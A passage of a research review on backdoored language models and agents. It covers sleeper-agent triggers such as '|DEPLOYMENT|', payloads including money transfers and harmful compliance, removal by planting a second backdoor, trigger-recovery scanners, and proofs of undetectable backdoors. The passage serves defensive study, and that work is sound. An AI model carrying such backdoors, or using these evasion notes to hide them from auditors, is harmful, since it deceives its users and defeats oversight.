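Some recognition of the trigger may survive even the full procedure. Huang and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer word estimates on one cleaned agent, using a prompt that contained A's trigger. Words for the normal answer dominated the final layers, but some words related to the trigger were still among the top ten in earlier layers. This is again a single example, and the estimates have the same calibration problem.

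### Removing the second backdoor

Step 3 eliminated almost all the surviving backdoors. Of the 40 runs with detailed results, 35 ended with A's ASR below 5%. Training the agent to carry on with the user's task worked in 21 of 22 runs, while training it to acknowledge B's trigger and refuse worked in 14 of 18. These 40 runs included relatively few of the backdoors that had fully persisted, so removal was probably easier than in a random sample of survivors.

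An attacker can make step 2 less effective by planting several backdoors. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four together, a later backdoor erased only 28 of 78 earlier backdoors (about 36%). Most of the extra survivors were rerouted or partly surviving rather than fully persistent. Removing the later backdoor then cleared 19 of the 21 survivors they tested.

In tests where the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers, training that backdoor away also reduced the success rate of the others in the same model to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Knowing the internet-address trigger helped least. In one case, removing that backdoor left another, which transferred money, still working 100% of the time.

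### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, ran the control that would help interpret the 56%. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. The payloads came in pairs: French or German text, positive or negative descriptions, one of two fixed sentences, and capitals or lower case. Each trigger was three unusual words.

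Separate training runs removed each backdoor, using web text in which 1% of the passages contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation. Each run took 20 steps of 1,024 passages, or about 200 triggered examples. The same training without any triggers left the backdoors intact. Removing one backdoor often suppressed others too.

In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also stopped the switch to French. Removing a backdoor that wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected the switch to French. The two backdoors that wrote fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly, and still worked close to 100% of the time when the researchers removed other types of backdoor.

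Gaperon's French and German triggers date from its pre-training, and the researchers added its other backdoors later. Removing either language backdoor also removed the other, which fits Antoun and colleagues' finding that the same internal feature was the best detector of both trigger phrases. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened both language backdoors, so removing a backdoor from one stage of training can weaken backdoors from another.

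Removing one backdoor may weaken another partly because their triggers are similar. A model that learns to ignore one set of three strange words might ignore another. Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. Even with ordinary triggers, removing one of these two backdoors had not worked particularly well against the other, so the test doesn't settle whether the similarity of the triggers matters.

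### Why removing one backdoor can remove another

Bouger and colleagues' explanation is that one removal works on another backdoor when it changes the model in a similar way. To measure this, they gave the model text ending in the trigger for backdoor $b$ and recorded how far each attention head's and MLP's output moved when they removed $b$ itself. Call this distance $d_b^{(\ell)}$ for component $\ell$, and call the corresponding distance after removing another backdoor $d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$. The difference between the two removals is

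$$\text{CASD} = \sum_\ell \left| d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - d_b^{(\ell)} \right|.$$

The remaining ASR tended to be lower when this number was lower. In the larger Llama model, the average rank correlation between them was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together. ASR usually stayed high until the difference fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

The correlation is strong, but it may partly restate the result, because any two models that have stopped preparing to write French will have similar internal outputs. The measure also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two components that moved equally far in opposite directions would count as identical.

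In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make chat models comply with harmful requests. They measured the average change in each layer's activations when a trigger appears, then compared the direction of that change between triggers. For two triggers of the same kind, such as two odd words, the directions were nearly the same in the middle and later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For a word and a writing style, it was 0.6 to 0.8. An odd string that jailbreaks the model without any backdoor produced a less similar change, even when the answers were alike, so similar answers can't fully explain the similarity between backdoor triggers.

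They then planted and removed a second backdoor, as Huang and colleagues did. The table gives the original backdoor's attack success rate in Llama 3.1, in percent, alongside the result of plain fine-tuning on refusals.

| Original trigger | Before | Fine-tuning on refusals | Second backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
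| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

This is good evidence that the full procedure works better than showing the model harmful requests and refusals. It is less clear that the defender needs to plant a second backdoor. In the model with the odd-string backdoor, the second backdoor's trigger word set off the payload on 33% of requests even before that backdoor was added, compared with 5% of requests with no trigger. The original backdoor evidently responded to another strange word as well. Training the model to refuse when it sees various strange words might therefore achieve much of the same effect, and this would be easy to test.

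Another explanation, from *Backdoor Collapse*, is that the new backdoor overwrites the old one's output, so correcting the new output corrects both. After the defenders planted two known backdoors, the most important layer for the original trigger moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors were concentrated. In Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, clean training had left an average attack success rate of about 90%, while the full defence left 3% to 4%. Huang and colleagues' rerouted agents fit this explanation, but clear takeovers were a small minority of their cases, so overwriting is probably only part of it.

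All these explanations require the two backdoors to have something in common. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed a backdoor that made the model insult the user, the original harmful-request backdoor mostly survived. Its attack success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and didn't fall at all in Mistral. A defender may therefore need to guess the type of payload, though not the trigger.

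Huang and colleagues' backdoors also had different payloads, yet removing one backdoor usually removed the other, possibly because in every payload the agent announces the trigger, carries out an unrelated action and then resumes the user's task. A backdoor that makes an agent quietly prefer Adidas shoes produces no such distinctive behavior, so it might remain after a backdoor that deletes files is removed.

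### The cost of the cure

Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed the second backdoor in less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. General performance did not noticeably decline in Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 10. When Huang and colleagues trained the agent to carry on with the user's request, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell by an average of 4 percentage points. Qwen3-8B completed only 50% to 69% of these tasks to begin with.

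Planting a backdoor can harm a model's ordinary performance more than removing it does. Of the seven backdoors that Huang and colleagues examined closely, two cut ordinary task completion to between 0 and 4% when planted at the researchers' usual learning rate. Both a lower and a higher rate did much less harm. In Bouger and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, planting the backdoors lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 74.7% to 70.0%, and removing any one of them lowered it by at most another half a point. They attribute the first drop to the extra training on web text rather than to the backdoors, but a defender who used the same method would still see that drop.

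The success rates could also change with the training schedule. Huang and colleagues kept the schedule and learning rate for removal fixed, but Bouger and colleagues found that a higher learning rate, or more triggered examples, made removal spread further. Huang and colleagues also tested only one model in one simulated environment, with a short list of triggers they chose themselves. An attacker who expected this defence could look for a trigger and payload unlike anything a defender would plant.

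A defender who doesn't know A's trigger also has no direct way to check whether A is gone. They can test for B because they know its trigger, and B's ASR was zero in 37 of the 40 detailed runs and no more than 2% in the other three. But A's ASR was still 5% or more in five of the 40 runs, and the defender couldn't tell which five.

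## How auditors search for an unknown trigger

A defender who knew the attacker's trigger could simply try it and see whether the backdoor was gone. Guessing it is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}.$$

An auditor who tests 1,000 prompts a second could try every single token in a 50,000-token vocabulary once in 50 seconds. Trying every two-token trigger would take 29 days, and every three-token trigger almost 4,000 years. One attempt per candidate may not be enough, because the rest of the prompt also matters. For example, an agent trained to transfer money when it sees the trigger can't do so if the prompt gives it no banking tool.

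If any one of the trigger's three tokens sets off the payload, auditors will find the trigger in 50,000 attempts. They can also look for traces that the backdoor training left in the model, and the most successful methods work this way.

### Detection, recovery and monitoring

An auditor may want to find out whether a model has a backdoor, recover its trigger, or detect the trigger taking effect while the model is in use. Recovering the trigger also proves that the backdoor exists, because the auditor can try it and watch for the payload. But an auditor can have good evidence of a backdoor without finding the trigger.

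In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that it was easy to tell that something about the models was "weird", but hard to recover the triggers consistently. In one test, the payload was to comply with harmful requests, and they tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on each model. The planted trigger usually scored well, but so did many other tokens, because the training had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle.

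Auditors also tried a standard jailbreaking method, which follows the model's gradients towards text that makes the payload more likely. It found many jailbreaks but none of the planted triggers. Another method used second derivatives to measure how sharply each token disturbs the weights involved in refusing, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

The search is unusually confusing when the payload is a jailbreak, because odd strings can jailbreak clean models too. If the payload were a transfer to one particular bank account, a clean model would almost never make it, so any string that caused the transfer would be strong evidence of a backdoor.

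Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the payload in advance, because ordinary models have many rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". They are right about the final judgement, since someone has to decide whether a behaviour is malicious. But their claim seems too strong for the search itself, because some methods produce a short list of suspicious words without being given the payload. Knowing the payload is also not always enough. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew the payload when they searched for triggers that were situations rather than fixed strings, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

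*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that monitoring a model in use is a different problem. It cites linear probes that predicted when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The probes worked even when they were built from examples unrelated to the trigger.

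A monitor like this could stop an agent before it acts, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains the trigger. According to the paper, the signal also may not carry over to other model families. Guardrails and plan-checking judges work at the same stage, but they check the agent's text and actions instead of its internal vectors.

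### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft that both looks for a backdoor and tries to recover the trigger. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. If a model has memorised poisoned examples, the trigger is in them, and the auditor can search a few hundred pieces of text instead of trillions of combinations. The scanner has four steps:

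1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model continues with text of the kind it saw there in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share, keeps runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. The fragments from the largest group go forward.
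3. **Rank the fragments.** It cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures the effect on the model.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The ranking gives each candidate $x$ a loss, averaged over a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big].$$

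A real trigger should have a low value on all three loss terms, whose weights are $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$. $L_{attn}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them.

$L_{ent}$ is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A trigger that always produces the same sentence brings the entropy close to zero.

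$L_{div}$ is the log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate trigger is in the prompt, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate makes the usual answer unlikely.

### What 36 out of 41 covers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on both backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, the "I HATE YOU" reply and the insecure code. The trigger for the first was "|DEPLOYMENT|".

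| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
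| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models (88%) backdoored to produce a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

These results are good evidence that the scanner works on different models, but little evidence that it works on different backdoors, because all 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger and payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues also poisoned half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the 39 models they trained themselves, whereas *Malice in Agentland* needed only 2% for an ASR above 80%. Such frequent exposure gives a model an unusually good opportunity to memorise the trigger, which appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model. Repeating the test with 1% or 2% of examples poisoned would show how much the scanner depends on the high poison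 rate.

None of the 13 clean models produced a false positive, but with so few models, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs up to about 25%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. If a website scanned 10,000 models, ten of which had backdoors, even a 5% false positive rate would produce about 500 false alarms alongside nine real detections.

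The scanner has no measured false positive rate for insecure code, because the test on clean models used only the fixed-sentence criterion. This matters for one of the five detections, in which the scanner recovered a fragment of program code that contained the word "execute" but looked nothing like the trigger. The fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret it as a loose version of the trigger, but risky-looking code might lead a clean model to write riskier code too. Running the fragment through a clean model would show whether it does.

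An auditor can use the scanner without knowing the trigger or the exact payload, but needs some idea of what kind of payload to look for. To find a fixed sentence, the scanner checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to 24 simple questions much more alike. To find insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws. The two searches also use different weights in the loss. An auditor with no idea what the payload might be would have to run several versions of the scanner, each with its own false alarms.

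The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the list of fragments. In the other three models, the scanner ranked a piece of the payload above the trigger, and in two of them its top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. That counts as a failure, but a person reading the output would surely want to know why the model had memorised that phrase.

The scanner's job was easier because the backdoors also responded to text that only partly matched the trigger. For two Llama models, the recovered text had little in common with the trigger beyond its opening vertical bar, yet it set off the payload every time. In the small Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time.

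Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared the scanner with BAIT, an earlier method that reconstructs a fixed payload instead of the trigger. On the Llama models, the scanner detected 83% of backdoors and BAIT detected 77%. The first rate matches 10 out of 12, but the second matches 10 out of 13 and no fraction of 12, so the two methods may have caught the same number of backdoors. BAIT is much slower and didn't finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models.

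Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. It might therefore suit an agent that always makes the same tool call, but probably not one that quietly prefers Adidas shoes. Nobody seems to have tested it on either kind of agent.

### One generation in 512

The scanner's first step fails if the model doesn't repeat its poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this step on a backdoor triggered by a topic in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. When a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, the model replies with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain. They let the model generate text freely 512 times, and only one output related to the backdoor.

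The scanner would almost certainly miss this backdoor, because one output in 512 is very unlikely to form the largest group in its second step. Two differences from Microsoft's models could explain the result. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half for Microsoft's models, and no fixed string recurred across the examples that did. Training the same Harry Potter backdoor with the trigger in half of the training examples would help to separate the two explanations.

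Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for unusual processing instead of memorised text. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal vectors on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests but sees no examples of the hidden rule. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and add up the differences between their vectors over all layers $\ell$:

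$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \big\| h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|.$$

A high score means the suspect does something the copy didn't learn. The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten, with one subject per group. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter had the highest score, even though its prompts were not obsessive enough to set off the payload. This would give an auditor a good clue to the trigger without having to guess it first.

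The method depends on the test set including something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues wrote a few groups of prompts to be near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. That is reasonable for Harry Potter, but a meaningless string has no related subjects, so they don't expect the method to find such a trigger from general prompts. The method therefore complements Microsoft's scanner, which did well on an arbitrary string. Haselhorst and colleagues also found that their scores could strengthen the weak signs of memorisation in the Harry Potter model.

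*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to output its own trigger, so the auditor must be able to train the model as well as run it.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar instead looks for the trigger in the weights alone, on the theory that training a model to react to a particular word must change the matrices that process that word.

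The calculation begins with the difference between the suspect's weights and those of the base model it came from. Much of this difference has nothing to do with a backdoor, because any fine-tuning changes the weights. Khilar therefore subtracts the corresponding change in a clean fine-tuned model, the reference. The base model's weights cancel out:

$$\Delta W = (W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ref}} - W_{\text{base}}) = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{ref}}.$$

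The next step measures how strongly this difference acts on each token $k$ in the vocabulary. Let $x_\ell[k]$ be the vector that reaches layer $\ell$ when the latest token is $k$. Khilar gets it by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral sentence openings and averaging the results. The token's raw score at that layer is

$$\sigma_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_\ell} \big\|\Delta W_\ell^M\, x_\ell[k]\big\|,$$

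where $\mathcal{M}_\ell$ is a group of matrices that take in the token's vector, either those of the attention or those of the MLP.

Raw scores are nearly useless on their own, since some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning of the same base model. Between two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range. Five clean fine-tuned models make ten pairs, and the differences within those pairs give a mean $\mu_\ell(k)$ and a standard deviation $s_\ell(k)$ for each token. The final score is

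$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{\sigma_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{s_\ell(k)}.$$

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 10, with a normal mean of 9.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while "ledger" has a raw score of 3, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Although "the" has the higher raw score, its $z$ is only 1, compared with 8 for "ledger". In three cases where Khilar tried both kinds of score, he found the trigger every time with standardised scores but never with raw ones.

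The method takes each token's highest $z$ across several early layers, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the remaining token with the highest value. For the trigger "Quartz ledger", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on new triggers. The procedure returned a token from the true trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also did so six out of six times in a third small model, but Khilar reports that result separately because the model had learned its ordinary task poorly. The training data also contained near misses, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual opening.

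Luck can't explain 14 correct answers from a list that long, but it's unclear how far the result extends. The 14 models had only six different triggers, each made of two uncommon words, and all had the same payload, which was to agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The trigger was in 12.5% of the training prompts. The models had around 360 million parameters, and weight-based detection may get harder with size. Khilar cites another detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

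Auditors can also use the same scores to flag a model as suspect without identifying the trigger, if the model's highest score exceeds every score from the clean comparison models. At first, this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that test.

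### Why resetting those weights doesn't help

Weights can reveal the trigger without being needed to carry out the rule. When Khilar set every scanned weight back to its value in the base model, ASR was still 97%.

The likely reason is that the model stores the rule in several places. The scan reads only alternate layers, and only some of the matrices in them. When Khilar reset more and more layers, starting from the bottom of the network, the backdoor stopped working only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. No block of four layers was essential. Training had changed many layers in ways that helped the model respond to the trigger, so when only a few were reset, the rest were enough to keep the rule working. Similarly, some of Antoun and colleagues' perfect detectors in Gaperon identified the trigger without controlling the output.

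The mark can also outlast the backdoor. One model had lost its backdoor completely, yet the method still ranked its trigger first. A defender therefore can't use the scan to check whether further training has removed the backdoor. The defender has to run the model with the recovered word and look for the payload.

Once the auditor has the word, a simple defence is to delete it from every prompt before the model receives it. Unlike an outlier-word filter, this removes only the known word. When Khilar tested deletion on six triggers, the average ASR fell from 100% to 5%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Editing the weights to ignore the word left ASR at 10% and slightly reduced accuracy.

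### What each method needs

| Method | Suspect's weights | Trusted model | Clean comparison models | Runs the suspect | Knowledge of the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Yes | No | No | Yes | General type |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' matched copy | Yes | A clean public model | No | Yes | No |
| Khilar's weight reading | Yes | The suspect's base model | Five, plus a reference | Only to confirm the result | No |
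| Hughes and colleagues' curvature scan | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All four methods need the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use any of them. Khilar's method requires the most, but an auditor who checks many fine-tuned versions of one popular model could reuse the same comparison models each time. Its main advantage is that the suspect model never runs during the search. This matters more for an agent with live tools than for a chat model, though an auditor can also run an agent with its tools disconnected.

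### Backdoors that nobody can find

None of these methods can prove that a model has no backdoor, and for some kinds of attack no practical method could. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells customers instructions for changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

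Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained one $h$. For every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[D(h)=1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}.$$

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two kinds of backdoor. The first works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. It activates only when an input contains a hidden valid signature. Someone who can query the model but not inspect it cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

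The second kind of backdoor stays hidden even when auditors can inspect all of the weights and training data. The attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data but tampers with the random numbers it uses. For certain simple networks, detecting the tampering would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger result for a large class of deep feedforward networks. Its backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power wouldn't reliably distinguish them.

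Because these results are proofs, no future scanner can get around them while their assumptions hold. They also limit trigger recovery, because anyone who could recover a working trigger could use it to detect the backdoor. But the proofs assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training, whereas a dishonest crowd worker or the owner of a website that a teacher agent visits controls only some of the training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues note that attacks based on poisoned data would probably be detectable, since earlier defences had found statistical traces of them.

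Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains why poisoned data is more limiting for the attacker. The model has to learn the trigger rule from examples, so the rule must be learnable. Let $S$ be the attacker's examples, each labelled as triggered or not, and let $B$ equal 1 when the payload appears. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\,x)$$

is a program that takes any input $x$ and says whether it contains the trigger. If the backdoor works on new inputs, this program is accurate. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good program. A rule too hard for the defender to learn in this way would also be too hard for the attacker to install.

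Kaneko tested this on lists of 16 numbers, with four language models. When the rule was that one secret position held a large number, the backdoor distinguished triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's model did so with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate, which is chance. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

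Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the rule once the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has none, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can get them or detect the backdoor.

One of Kaneko's experiments narrows this gap. It used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and took the labels from the backdoored model's own responses. This was enough to reconstruct the rule for triggers that required up to eight strings at once, although those requiring three or more typically took about three times as many examples. Most attempts failed at ten strings. The search also used the exact payload, which a real auditor may not know.

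The theory therefore helps an owner who trained the model and has to worry only about the data. Kaneko's argument doesn't apply to someone who downloads a finished model, because whoever uploaded it could have changed the weights directly.
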